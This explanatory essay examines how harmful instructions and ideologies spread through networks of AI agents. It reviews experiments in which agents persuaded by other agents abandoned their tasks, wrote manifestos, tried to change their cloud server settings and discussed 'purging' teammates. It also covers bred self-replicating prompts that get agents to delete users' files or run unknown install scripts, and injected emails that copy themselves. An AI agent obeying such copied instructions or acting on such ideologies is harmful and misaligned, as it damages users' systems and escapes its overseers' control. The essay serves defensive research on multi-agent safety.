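They worked out the required width on a ring where everyone has ties to the nearest few people. Suppose adoption takes two adopting contacts. Two ties from the converted neighborhood are needed to convert the first person in the new one. The second person already has a tie to the first, so one more tie from outside is enough, which makes three in all. If adoption takes *a* adopting contacts, the critical width is

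*a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 = *a*(*a* + 1)/2.

It is 1 for simple contagion, 3 when two contacts are needed, 6 for three and 10 for four.

A long tie, which connects people who are otherwise far apart, is usually a bridge of width one. It gives simple contagion a shortcut but is too narrow for a behavior that needs reinforcement. Replacing local ties with random long ones can even hinder complex contagion by leaving fewer of the wide bridges it relies on. In simulations with 40,000 people who had eight contacts each, a behavior that required two adopting contacts spread to almost everyone when up to about 10% of the ties were replaced, and to almost no one when more were. For a behavior that required three, the limit was about 3%. Below the limit, a moderate number of random ties could speed up the spread.

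### Both kinds of contagion on nine agents

Suppose all four A agents have adopted a behavior and never give it up. If one exposure is enough for an agent to adopt it, X adopts it from A1, B1 from X, and the other three B agents from B1.

If an agent adopts a behavior only after two of its contacts have, the behavior stops at X. A1 has adopted it, but X's only other contact, B1, is on the far side and has not.

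If an agent adopts a behavior once at least half of its contacts have, X adopts it because A1, one of its two contacts, already has. B1 has four contacts, and its teammates have not adopted the behavior, so X alone is not enough and the behavior stops at B1. X's low degree raises its bridging coefficient and also makes it easy to convert under this rule.

Adding two-way channels between the groups can allow the behavior to cross. The table shows how far it spreads after each new channel.

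| Channels between the groups | One exposure is enough | Two adopting contacts needed | Half of one's contacts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A1–X–B1 | Reaches everyone | Stops at X (has 1) | Stops at B1 (has 1 of 4) |
| Also A1–B1 | Reaches everyone | Stops at X and B1 (each has 1) | Stops at B1 (has 2 of 5) |
| Also A2–B1 | Reaches everyone | Converts B1 and X, then stops (B2, B3 and B4 each have 1) | Converts B1, then stops (B2, B3 and B4 each have 1 of 3) |
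| Also A3–B2 | Reaches everyone | Reaches everyone | Reaches everyone |

Both of the stricter rules require at least three extra channels, and those channels have to converge on the same few agents. If the three had been A2–B2, A3–B3 and A4–B4, no B agent would have had more than one adopting contact, so none would have adopted the behavior. For a defender worried about complex contagion, an agent with several separate contacts in another group may matter more than a larger number of scattered links.

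The example also shows that betweenness can miss an agent whose removal would stop the spread. Once A1 and B1 have a direct channel, no shortest path between two other agents runs through X, so X's betweenness falls from 16 to 0. Yet with all three extra channels in place and a requirement of half, deleting X would still stop the spread, because B1 would have two adopters among five contacts instead of three among six.

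### How firm is the need for reinforcement?

These results assume a strict threshold, so an agent with one adopter too few never adopts the behavior. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) challenges the weakness of long ties on this ground, arguing that they speed up spread once adoption involves some chance. Centola and Macy had already tried probabilistic thresholds and still found that random ties hindered spread, but agents in their version could also drop the behavior after adopting it.

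*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) examines when each side is right by comparing clustered networks, where people's contacts know one another, with random ones. In its model, each exposure converts a person with probability *p*₁ until that person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability *p*₂ afterwards. Clustered ties provide more reinforcement, while random ties reach more people. Even in the conditions that favored clustering most, clustered networks beat random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations examined. Clustering helped mainly when *p*₁ was close to 0 and *p*₂ close to 1.

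Even a small *p*₁ can add up over many messages. Suppose X usually needs two adopting contacts, but each message from a single one still has a 1% chance of getting X to adopt the behavior. After 100 messages from A1, the chance that X has adopted it is 63%. Wan and colleagues also found that clustering matters less when adopters remain influential for longer. A poisoned file in a shared folder can stay influential until someone deletes it, so a narrow bridge offers less protection if agents keep rereading the file.

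Researchers can measure whether AI agents need reinforcement, and how strictly, because they can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a person. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told small language models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, then asked the models whether they accepted it too. The probability of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers had accepted the claim and then rising steeply as the number grew.

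The number of peers needed for a 50% chance of acceptance varied widely. For a plausible claim, it was about three if the peers were experts and 9.4 if they were unreliable. Agents with a credulous personality accepted claims from a single peer, while agents with a hardened personality never accepted them. A bridge of a given width could therefore be enough for a behavior to spread to one group of agents but not to another, even if both groups ran on the same model.

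In networks of 30 agents, a claim near the tipping point reached an average of 67% of agents when the network was clustered and 43% when it was random, as Centola and Macy would predict. But the standard instructions told each agent that it tends to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, so the experimenters had partly written the need for reinforcement into the prompt. The claims were about weather and, in a second test, commuting times, and agents might treat a request to break a rule differently.

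### What happens when researchers measure the response directly

Watts's rule depends on the fraction of an agent's contacts that have adopted a behavior, while a rule such as "two adopting contacts" depends on their number. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that neither kind of rule describes AI agents.

They used Mistral 7B, a small model with openly available weights. The prompt described the agent as a social media user trying to maximize engagement, showed it a post, and stated how many of the peers it followed supported the post. The agent then answered yes or no when asked whether to reshare it. Each of the four posts made one claim in a single sentence: migration must be limited, migration must be stopped, the police should be defunded, or everybody should have the right to own a gun.

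The researchers defined *f*(*m*, *k*) as the probability that an agent shares a post at a single exposure when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared it. They estimated this probability from 200 queries for each combination of post, *m* and *k*, with *k* ranging from 1 to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

How likely an agent was to share a post depended on both the number and the fraction of its contacts who had shared it. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once 28–34% of those contacts (about 6 or 7) had shared. For agents with 152 contacts, the figure was 8–12% (about 12 to 18 contacts).

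The content mattered most for agents with few contacts, such as a go-between in X's position. The figures below are the probabilities that an agent shares when exactly one of its contacts has shared.

| Post | One of two contacts | One of three contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Defund the police | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Limit migration | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Stop migration | 0.04 | 0.02 |

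X has two contacts. If B1 had three contacts instead of four, these figures would give the chance of each post getting from A1 through X to B1. The gun post would reach B1 82% of the time (1.00 × 0.82), and the post about stopping migration less than 0.1% of the time (0.04 × 0.02). Both cases have the same agents, model and map, and differ by only one sentence.

### From one agent to a thousand

Baumann and Starnini then released the posts in networks of 1,000 agents, each of which made its decisions by querying the model. Two networks had random links, with an average of two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. A third had hubs and an average of about six contacts per agent. A randomly chosen share of agents shared the post at the start. Each of the others queried the model whenever another of its contacts shared the post, and no agent could undo a share.

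An agent with *m* sharing contacts has therefore had *m* chances to share, one at each level of support. The probability that it has shared by then is

*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

If *f* always equaled β, this would be the formula for simple contagion, with *m* in place of *n*. But here each new sharer can change the chance of conversion as well as provide another opportunity for it.

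Using the measured *f*, the researchers predicted the size of the cascades without querying the model again. The predictions were close to the results of the full simulations, except that two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The close match is partly a result of the design, because the agents saw only the post, *m* and *k*. The predictions failed badly when the researchers left out *k*, which is more informative than the match.

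They did this by averaging the response over all the degrees in a network, so that an agent's decision depended only on the fraction of its contacts that had shared. In the network with hubs, 71% of agents had three to five contacts. Only 11% had ten or more, but these agents accounted for 94% of the weight in the average because they had many different degrees. Well-connected agents respond to a smaller fraction of sharers, so the average made ordinary agents look much easier to convert than they were. It predicted that posts starting with 1% of agents or fewer would reach half the network, but they needed to start with 4–13%.

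Averaging can also underestimate spread. In the sparsest network, the average gave an agent a 45% chance of sharing the gun post when one of its three contacts had shared it, but direct measurement gave 82%. The prediction then missed a cascade that reached most of the network. Giving more weight to common numbers of contacts reduced the errors overall but didn't remove them. Testing an agent in a single large group worked even worse in nearly every case. The unweighted average was exact only where all agents had the same number of contacts, and its error grew as those numbers became more unequal.

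Therefore, if a company runs a safety test on an agent among ten peers and finds that two bad examples don't sway it, the company has learned little about how the agent will respond to 20 bad examples among 100.

A map of the network can't make up for the missing measurements either. For three of the posts, the network with an average of five contacts was easier to tip than the one with two. The gun post showed the reverse, with about 3% of agents enough to start a large cascade in the sparser network and 6% in the denser one. Someone with only the two maps could not tell which network was safer. The researchers also looked for a correction factor based on the network's statistics, but the error it would have to correct differed between posts by a factor of about two on the same network, after adjusting for how strongly each response depended on degree. The outcome depends on how agents respond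 at the particular values of *m* and *k* that the cascade encounters, and those values vary with the content as well as the network.

The study's numbers shouldn't be applied to other systems. It used one small model and one prompt, and the agents had no memory, so they could not grow tired of a post or remember having rejected it. They decided only whether to share a political opinion, not whether to hand over a password or delete a file. Larger models with extensive safety training may be harder to sway, or may respond to different things. The networks were artificial and had little clustering, so they lacked the tightly knit communities between which a bridge would matter most. Still, the agents' response depended on both the content and the number of contacts, which is a good reason to measure that response in a system before relying on a map of its network.

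### The same bridge for an instruction and for a norm

A bridge can matter a great deal for the spread of a copied instruction but very little for the spread of a norm. In Microsoft's wallet experiment, one message was enough to convert an agent. If X is the only connection between two groups, blocking such messages at X protects the whole group on the other side. But if agents adopt a norm only when several of their contacts follow it, the norm would probably not cross at X anyway, so guarding X gains little. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) argues more generally that the topology and the adoption rule jointly determine which parts of a network matter. Long ties that speed up simple contagion may hold back a norm when they connect two groups through only a few independent paths.

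A defender worried about norms should therefore watch for bridges that are getting wider. Each new channel between two teams may look harmless, and each one lowers the betweenness of the existing go-between, so the network appears to depend less on any single point. In the nine-agent example, the third extra channel let the behavior reach everyone. It is also better to act before the norm has crossed. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, once all the agents had accepted a claim, they kept believing it after the researchers withdrew the pressure that established it.

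A shared store can be a wide bridge even though it is a single point on the map. Suppose the two groups shared a forum instead of X, and every agent read all the posts. Each B agent would see posts from seven peers, including all four A agents. The behavior would cross at once, whether an agent needed two of its contacts to adopt it first or half of them.

A norm might cross a bridge only one channel wide if a single message reports that many agents have adopted it. In both experiments, the prompt represented the model's peers only as a number. If X told B1 that eight of ten agents on the other side had already agreed, B1 might therefore respond much as it would to eight real contacts. Neither study tested whether agents discount such second-hand reports.

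## What have experiments passed from one agent to the next?

To get from A1 to B1 in the nine-agent network, a behavior has to take hold in X and be passed on in a form that takes hold in B1. Baumann and Starnini's experiment didn't test the second step, because their agents saw only how many contacts had shared a post, not anything those contacts had written. In other experiments, agents have sent one another images, messages and files. One of these experiments was a small but direct test of a bridge, because an ideology had to pass through a single go-between.

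### An image that software copies

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that can read images as well as text. In each round, the researchers paired all the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album of recent images and asked the other a question about it. The other agent answered, and the software added the image to that agent's album as well.

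The researchers then altered an image so that agents would tend to pick it and, on seeing it, produce harmful questions and answers. They gave the image to one agent and did nothing further. Within 27 to 31 rounds, almost all of the million agents were producing harmful questions and answers.

A short equation describes the spread. Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the image. *T* is the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks a question of an agent without it, and *R* is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, which happens when newer images push it out of the album. In any one chat, the probability that the questioner carries the image and the answerer doesn't is *c*(1 − *c*). There is one chat for every two agents, so new carriers make up ½*Tc*(1 − *c*) of the population in each round, while *Rc* of it stops carrying the image. The share in the next round is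 therefore

*c*′ = *c* + ½*Tc*(1 − *c*) − *Rc*.

At the start, *c* is so small that 1 − *c* is practically 1, and each round multiplies *c* by 1 + *T*/2 − *R*. The infection grows only if *T* > 2*R*. The 2 is there because a carrier asks the question, and so can infect its partner, in only half of its chats. As *c* rises, carriers increasingly meet other carriers, and growth stops when ½*T*(1 − *c*) = *R*, or

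*c* = 1 − 2*R*/*T*.

If *T* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.1, the share of infected agents settles at 75%. The share that behaves harmfully may be lower, since an infected agent doesn't necessarily do so in every round.

The size of the population affects only how long this takes, and only slightly. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every chance to infect succeeds and no agent recovers, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. However, the equation describes averages, and a single first carrier can lose the image before passing it on. With *T* at 0.8 and *R* at 0.1, about one outbreak in six would die out by chance.

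Random pairing leaves no bridges, because any agent can meet any other in the next round and there are no separate groups to connect. Suppose the million agents were split into two halves, with only one meeting between them per round, between a randomly chosen agent from each half. Once 75% of the first half carried the image, it would have a 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3 chance of crossing in each round, so it would cross after three or four rounds on average. The bridge would barely delay the image, but a filter on that one meeting could protect the half million agents on the other side.

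### Text that agents have to repeat

The image arrived unchanged at every hop because the software copied the file. Text is harder to pass on intact when an agent has to write it out again. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that a malicious instruction can spread from one language model to the next if it includes a command to repeat it. *A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that each had their own memory, in layouts where many agents had no direct contact with the attacker. The harmful content faded as agents relayed it, but it spread better once the researchers designed it to make agents copy it.

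An agent that receives a message normally replies to it or acts on it, and if it mentions the message to anyone else, it does so in its own words. At each hop, an agent may soften a claim, leave out an instruction or drop the subject.

### An ideology in a coding team

Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would pass on an idea because they had been persuaded of it. The six-agent coding team worked for 30 turns. Five agents took tasks from a common queue and could run commands, edit shared files and message their teammates. The sixth had the ideology in its standing instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the software warned the five that it was about to wipe their context, so that they would write whatever mattered to them in their memory files. The researchers used those files to determine which agents counted as infected.

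Two of the ideologies were benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were not (the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over people). The researchers had a language model revise the infected agent's instructions over about nine generations rather than writing them by hand. They kept the versions that produced the highest scores among the other five agents.

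When the infected agent could message everyone, the benign ideologies generally spread whichever model the team ran on. AI supremacy spread in teams running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's low score for the AI welfare ideology may be misleading. The scoring method counts an infection only if the agent writes it down, and DeepSeek agents didn't write this ideology into their memory files, apparently because they were poor at using them.

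Conversion changed what the agents did. Haiku agents converted to the whale cause wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, though they had no email. Gemini agents converted to AI supremacy abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and set up scripts to keep the message in place. In one trial out of 20, an agent tried to change the settings of the cloud server it was running on. Agents also discussed isolating or "purging" teammates that had not converted. Some of these discussions were between two agents that had both started without the ideology, so it was no longer coming only from its original source.

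### What happened at the go-between

Adoption was low in the layout with a single go-between, which the researchers call "separate". The ideologies mostly failed to spread at the second hop, from the go-between to the other agents, although the go-between converted some of them in some trials.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each attempt to convert an agent succeeds 60% of the time. In the fully connected layout, the infected agent makes five attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.4⁵, or 1%. In the separate layout, the whole team is protected if the attempt on the go-between fails, which happens 40% of the time. If the go-between does convert, each of the other four has a 60% chance of following, so the overall chance for each is 36%. A bridge therefore reduces the average spread but makes the outcome much less predictable.

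The go-between was probably also a worse advocate than the original agent, which had no other work and could refer to the full text of the ideology throughout. The go-between had code to write and knew the ideology only from messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that in the fully connected layout, the original agent did much of the spreading, and constant messages between agents could keep reinforcing the idea. In the separate layout, four agents had no contact with the original.

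The researchers also evolved the ideologies in the fully connected layout. They told the model revising the instructions that onward spread from agent to agent was essential, but a version could score well if the first agent persuaded all five teammates directly, even if none of them passed anything on. Selection therefore did little to favor instructions that were better at spreading through an intermediate agent.

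The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the first would apply to every bridge. If selection was the main problem, an attacker might get much better results by breeding an ideology to cross a go-between. The researchers tried something close to this in a second experiment.

### Ten hops with the context wiped each time

In the second experiment, an infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns in which it could send messages and edit its own files. The software then wiped both agents' contexts, leaving only their files. If the clean agent had become infected, it met a new clean agent next, and so on for up to ten hops. Each agent could edit its file of standing instructions, which the software loaded at the start of every session. It could also keep notes in other files, but had to open them to read them.

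At each hop, the researchers ran several such meetings and recorded the share in which the clean agent became infected. If that share is *p*, an infection grows when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others.

The ideologies from the coding team gave inconsistent results here, so the researchers bred new ones on two-hop chains, scoring them on how well the original view survived. Some of the new ideologies then stayed mostly intact for ten hops. Others did well during breeding but didn't last over longer chains.

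The contents changed for two reasons. Agents were often reluctant to delete the default standing instructions, so the ideology merged with them. One argument for AI supremacy absorbed the default advice to be resourceful and direct, and became an offer to write monitoring scripts while waiting for orders. Agents also retold the message in their own words and tended to make it more palatable. A campaign for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a custom of each agent recording that it had met the next. The versions that lasted usually included an instruction to copy them exactly, so breeding had produced texts that behaved much like the image in *Agent Smith*.

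The researchers also bred four instructions to take specific actions. One was to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, and another was to secretly alter a programming tool so that it marked the agents' work. The two more dangerous ones were to delete a user's files and to run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. Infection rates fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. An attempt to breed an instruction to steal secrets failed completely on Haiku but had some success on Gemini. More agents were infected with the installation script instruction than carried it out exactly, because some inspected the script before running it.

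The results of individual meetings indicate where the chain broke.

| Agent passing the instruction on | Infected the other agent | Failed to pass it on | Other agent didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, instruction in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, instruction only in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

A relayed instruction was no less persuasive than the original. When later agents had it in their standing instructions and passed it on, they succeeded 71% of the time (55 out of 77), compared with 62% for the first agent. But later agents passed the instruction on less often. Agents that kept it only in other files often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session and never raised it.

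Of the infected agents, 88% had the instruction in their standing instructions and 12% had it only in other files. The first group infected 55% of the agents they met and the second group 17%, so a later agent infected about half of those it met (0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 = 0.50). At that rate, an infection would grow if each agent met just over two others. If A1 were the first agent and there were one meeting at each hop, the instruction would reach B1 through X in about 31% of attempts (0.61 × 0.50). That figure would probably be much lower if X couldn't edit its own standing instructions, even though X would occupy the same position in the network.

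### Busy agents, crowded forums and resistant models

Giving agents a coding task also reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents worked on their project files instead of passing the instruction on. This supports the idea that the go-between in the coding team was partly just busy. Agents with blank standing instructions and nothing to do were easier to infect. Unlike a task, a strong personality gave no protection. One agent instructed to be a pirate agreed, in pirate dialect, to install the software and keep the message.

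Infection also fell when the opening prompt told the agents that they were on a social network, which made them more suspicious of strangers. The researchers then built a small imitation of Moltbook, where the instruction had to spread through public posts, and the same breeding method failed. Unrelated posts competed for the agents' attention, and when an agent became infected, its posts were too diluted to infect others. This result qualifies the earlier point that a forum read by both groups is a wide bridge.

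One version did have moderate success on the forum with agents running on Gemini 3 Flash. Its installation script directly overwrote the agent's standing instructions, so once an agent ran the script, infection no longer depended on how the agent judged the message or how carefully it copied the text.

Susceptibility varied between models in ways their general ability would not predict. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect in the chain as the smaller Haiku 4.5, although neither had accepted AI supremacy in the coding team. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted strongly, but less so when its standing instructions were blank. Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the payload directly into the first agent's standing instructions, that agent deleted it and warned the agent it was supposed to infect. A Sonnet agent in X's position would probably have ended the chain, even if the models on either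 side were highly susceptible.

Whatever their subject, the successful messages also often mentioned consciousness, persistence, resonance and "nodes" in a network. Papadopoulos and colleagues found these themes about as often in messages a model had just written as in those that had survived breeding, so the themes mostly reflect how language models tend to write such messages. Removing the themes made the harmful messages less effective on average, but some messages spread well without them. A filter for mystical language would therefore miss some of the successful ones.

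### How much a short warning helped

The warning that made agents almost immune in the chain was a single paragraph in each clean agent's standing instructions. It described "mind viruses" as patterns of thought that try to spread themselves. The protection held even when the researchers bred new messages against agents that had the warning.

Often the clean agent also convinced the infected one that it had been compromised, and the infected agent removed the payload from its own standing instructions. One infected agent replaced the payload with notes on how it had worked and advice to be more skeptical. Corrections can evidently travel back through the same channel as an infection, which is a reason not to cut that channel automatically.

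But the messages in this experiment were easy to recognize, because the warning described exactly that kind of message and they openly asked agents to copy them and recruit others. Agents may find it harder to recognize a request to copy a message when it looks like ordinary office work.

### Self-replicating prompt injections at OpenAI

OpenAI published an example of such a request on September 25, 2026, in a post called *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. The company had found the attacks in June with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the target's response and tries again, much as a human tester would.

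In the simplest case, a user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a training session. Hidden text in the email instructed the assistant to reply in Spanish and to quote the whole original message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant did both, so its reply contained the hidden text word for word. It passed on the instruction just by following a common email habit. Unlike the agents in the chain, it didn't have to believe in anything or try to recruit anyone.

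*AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes another case, in which a user asked an agent only for a spreadsheet, but a fake system warning hidden in a dataset got the agent to delete a report and then copy the attack into a file. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes a case in which an agent removed a security scan from a software build script. The email and file attacks worked on experimental models based on the small GPT-5.4-mini, and an attack through the workplace chat service Slack worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

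All of this took place in training and evaluation with simulated tools, and OpenAI reported no real incident. The published examples end when an agent copies the injection into its output. Cross notes that they don't include a second agent that reads the copy and repeats it. Even the Slack attack, which CBINEWS calls "multi-hop", led a single agent through a series of messages.

The missing step, in which the recipient's agent is fooled and passes the attack on, could be difficult because that agent might run on another model, or its user might never ask it to reply. Still, the chain experiment suggests that exact copies remain persuasive after several hops, so there is little reason to expect the second agent to be harder to fool than the first. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of the goals it gives GPT-Red when training new models to resist attacks.

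### Traits that drift during contact

Agents can also influence one another without passing on any particular text. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* reports a drift toward anti-social behavior among agents playing three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt. The agents played more than 3,500 games of five rounds each, and in every round they chatted briefly and then chose whether to cooperate. The researchers measured 12 traits before and after play by asking the agents yes-or-no questions about what they believed or would do.

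In some games, all three agents had the same default instructions. In others, one default agent played with a benevolent agent and a malicious one instructed to win by any means. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the default agent's scores on four anti-social traits: belief that the ends justify the means, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and willingness to manipulate people.

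| Model | Three default agents | With a benevolent and a malicious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +10.5 | +35.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +13.5 | +22.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.3 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −7.8 | −6.5 |

The first column serves as a comparison group. Llama and DeepSeek agents became more anti-social even without a malicious player, so playing a competitive game accounts for part of the drift. The difference between the columns is a better measure of contagion, and it is large for Llama, moderate for DeepSeek and close to zero for the other two. But it doesn't isolate the malicious agent's influence, because the mixed games also replaced another default player with a benevolent one.

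Repeating the default agent's original instructions before each of its turns increased the average rise in the mixed games from 35 to 42 points for Llama and from 23 to 34 for DeepSeek. The researchers think this is because the instructions didn't mention the cooperative traits that the model had at the start. The instructions called the agent a competitive game player, so repeating them may also have encouraged it to compete. Adding statements that the agent had strongly agreed with before the game, such as one about treating others with kindness, reduced the rise to about 10 points for Llama and eliminated it for DeepSeek.

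These are changes in what agents say about themselves, measured while the game was still in their context. The experiment doesn't show whether the changes would last after that context was wiped, or whether a Llama agent that had played with a malicious one would then influence a third agent that had not. To test this, researchers could have the affected agent play with a new group, with only the notes it had chosen to keep from the first game.

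### What survives a relay?

Exact copies have passed between agents most reliably. For the image in *Agent Smith* to spread, agents only had to pick it from an album. Instructions can spread nearly as reliably if they get agents to copy them word for word into a place where software will load them again. Once such content has reached a second agent, removing the first makes little difference.

Harm spreads less reliably when agents retell an idea in their own words. The idea may travel many hops, but by then it may no longer be harmful, or may be harmful in a different way. In the coding team, its spread also seemed to depend on steady pressure from the original agent, and usually failed when a busy agent had to pass the idea on. Drift in traits is the least certain to cross a bridge, because the only evidence comes from agents that talked directly to the malicious agent in every round.

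"Repeated contact" can mean hearing from several converted peers, as in complex contagion, or hearing many times from one persistent source. The coding team experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. In the fully connected layout, an agent could hear from both the source and teammates the source had already converted, while in the separate layout the last four agents could initially hear only from the go-between. In the chain, each clean agent met just one infected agent and about half still became infected, so one contact was often enough for instructions bred to spread this way.

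Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present danger limited, in part because attackers often have easier options. If all the agents share one machine, an attacker who takes over any one of them may be able to control the machine, and on an open forum an attacker can post the same message thousands of times. Spreading a message from agent to agent is worth the effort when the target has valuable permissions and outsiders can reach it only through other agents. The release agent in the invented software company is such a target, and the project file that both agents use is the bridge to it.

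## How much does a central position help a harmful agent?

The ideologies in the coding team spread far better when the infected agent could message everyone than when it had to go through one teammate. Researchers can measure the effect of position by placing the same harmful agent at different points in a network. Several groups have run similar experiments since 2024, mostly with agents that argue for a wrong answer or an unpopular convention, so their results are better evidence about persuasion than about instructions that agents copy word for word.

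### Five ways to connect six agents

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first systematic comparison of network topologies. Six agents running on GPT-4o-mini formed a chain, a ring, a binary tree, a star or a complete network, in which every agent can message every other. Each agent first answered a question alone. In each of the next nine rounds, it read its contacts' answers and reasons and revised its own answer. One of the six had instructions to push wrong answers.

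Before any contact, the other five agents got about 94% of the factual questions right, 64% of the commonsense questions and 87% of the maths problems. The table shows their accuracy after the last round.

| Topology | True-or-false facts | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 84.2% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Complete | 80.4% | 58.3% | 85.8% |
| Ring | 78.2% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
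| Tree | 75.0% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
| Star | 66.8% | 53.5% | 84.8% |

On factual questions, the star lost 28 percentage points and the chain lost only 9. On maths problems, the topology hardly mattered, perhaps because agents could check the reasoning themselves. The topology also made no difference when the attacker defended stereotypes, which the other agents almost always recognized. A better position helps an attacker only if it can persuade the other agents.

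The attacker's position may explain Yu and colleagues' results better than their own conclusion, that networks with fewer connections are safer. The complete network has the most connections, yet it did better than the star on all three tasks. The paper's centrality scores match an attacker at the end of the chain, the root of the tree and the hub of the star. They also imply that the star's outer agents were linked in a ring. The attacker's position therefore changed along with the topology, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

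One of those scores is eigenvector centrality, which is high for an agent whose contacts are themselves well connected. If a central attacker does more damage, accuracy should fall as this score rises. Yu and colleagues instead count the score as a poor guide to safety because it correlates negatively with accuracy. The rank correlation was −0.9 on the factual and commonsense questions and 0.1 on maths problems. Both figures are suggestive at best, because they come from only five topologies.

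The cleanest comparison is between the chain and the ring, because the only difference is that the ring also links the attacker to the agent at the far end. That agent was about 10 percentage points less accurate in the ring than in the chain.

### One stubborn agent in three places

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the attacker's position from the effect of the network's shape more carefully, by comparing an attacker at the hub of a star network with one at the edge of the same network. The paper based its predictions on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in a group.

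Let *b*(*i*) be agent *i*'s current belief in some answer, from 0 to 1, and *s*(*i*) its belief before any discussion. After one round of messages, the new belief is

*b*′(*i*) = γ × *s*(*i*) + (1 − γ) × α × *b*(*i*) + (1 − γ) × (1 − α) × Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *b*(*j*).

The sum runs over *i*'s contacts *j*, and *w*(*i*, *j*) is the share of its attention that *i* gives to *j*. The agent gives weight γ to its original belief. Of the remaining weight, a share α goes to its current belief and the rest to its contacts.

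Suppose γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, and the attacker is the hub of a star and completely certain of a wrong answer. An outer agent that starts with no belief in that answer hears only from the hub. After one round its belief is

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.40.

The agent's belief is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.4 = 0.56 after the second round and eventually settles at 0.67. In a complete network of six, the same agent gives the attacker only a fifth of its attention, so its belief is 0.08 after one round. It settles at 0.29 because the four other ordinary agents keep pulling it back toward the right answer.

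Abedini and colleagues tested the three positions with six agents, using six language models and 200 questions about common sense or the choice of a software tool. The attacker had instructions to keep defending a randomly chosen wrong answer. The attack success rate was the share of ordinary agents that started with the right answer and had a wrong one after ten rounds. It covered only questions that all the agents answered correctly without an attacker. The table compares the results with the invented example, assuming that agents divide their attention equally.

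| Attacker's place | Attacker's direct contacts | Average belief of the other five in the example | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Complete network | 5 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Outer agent of a star | 1 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The numbers in the last two columns measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. But Abedini and colleagues prove that the order of the numbers holds in the model for any network of three or more agents, if the ordinary agents have some attachment to their original beliefs and give the attacker the same weight in each layout.

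The attacker has five direct contacts both at the hub and in the complete network, but it succeeds about twice as often at the hub, so the number of contacts can't explain the difference. At the hub, it is also the only agent the others hear from, so nobody contradicts it. This is some evidence that controlling the only route between agents itself helps an attacker, as it would at a bridge.

Position matters less if the other agents are very agreeable. If γ is 0 for all of them, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts everyone in a connected network, and its position affects only how long this takes.

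The model predicts that adding ordinary agents protects a complete network but not a star whose hub is the attacker, because each outer agent still receives messages only from the hub. In the experiments, going from four to eight agents generally lowered the attack success rate, though by less when the attacker was the hub. *NetSafe* provides weaker evidence that adding agents helps. In its star, accuracy on factual questions peaked at 74.9% with seven ordinary agents and fell to 71.1% with nine. In the revised version of the paper, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that larger systems are more vulnerable.

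The Friedkin–Johnsen model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it to the first rounds only, it also predicted the last three rounds fairly well. However, the researchers had prompted the agents to have different degrees of stubbornness and persuasiveness, modeled on the theory, which probably made a good fit more likely.

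### Overturning a convention among 10,000 agents

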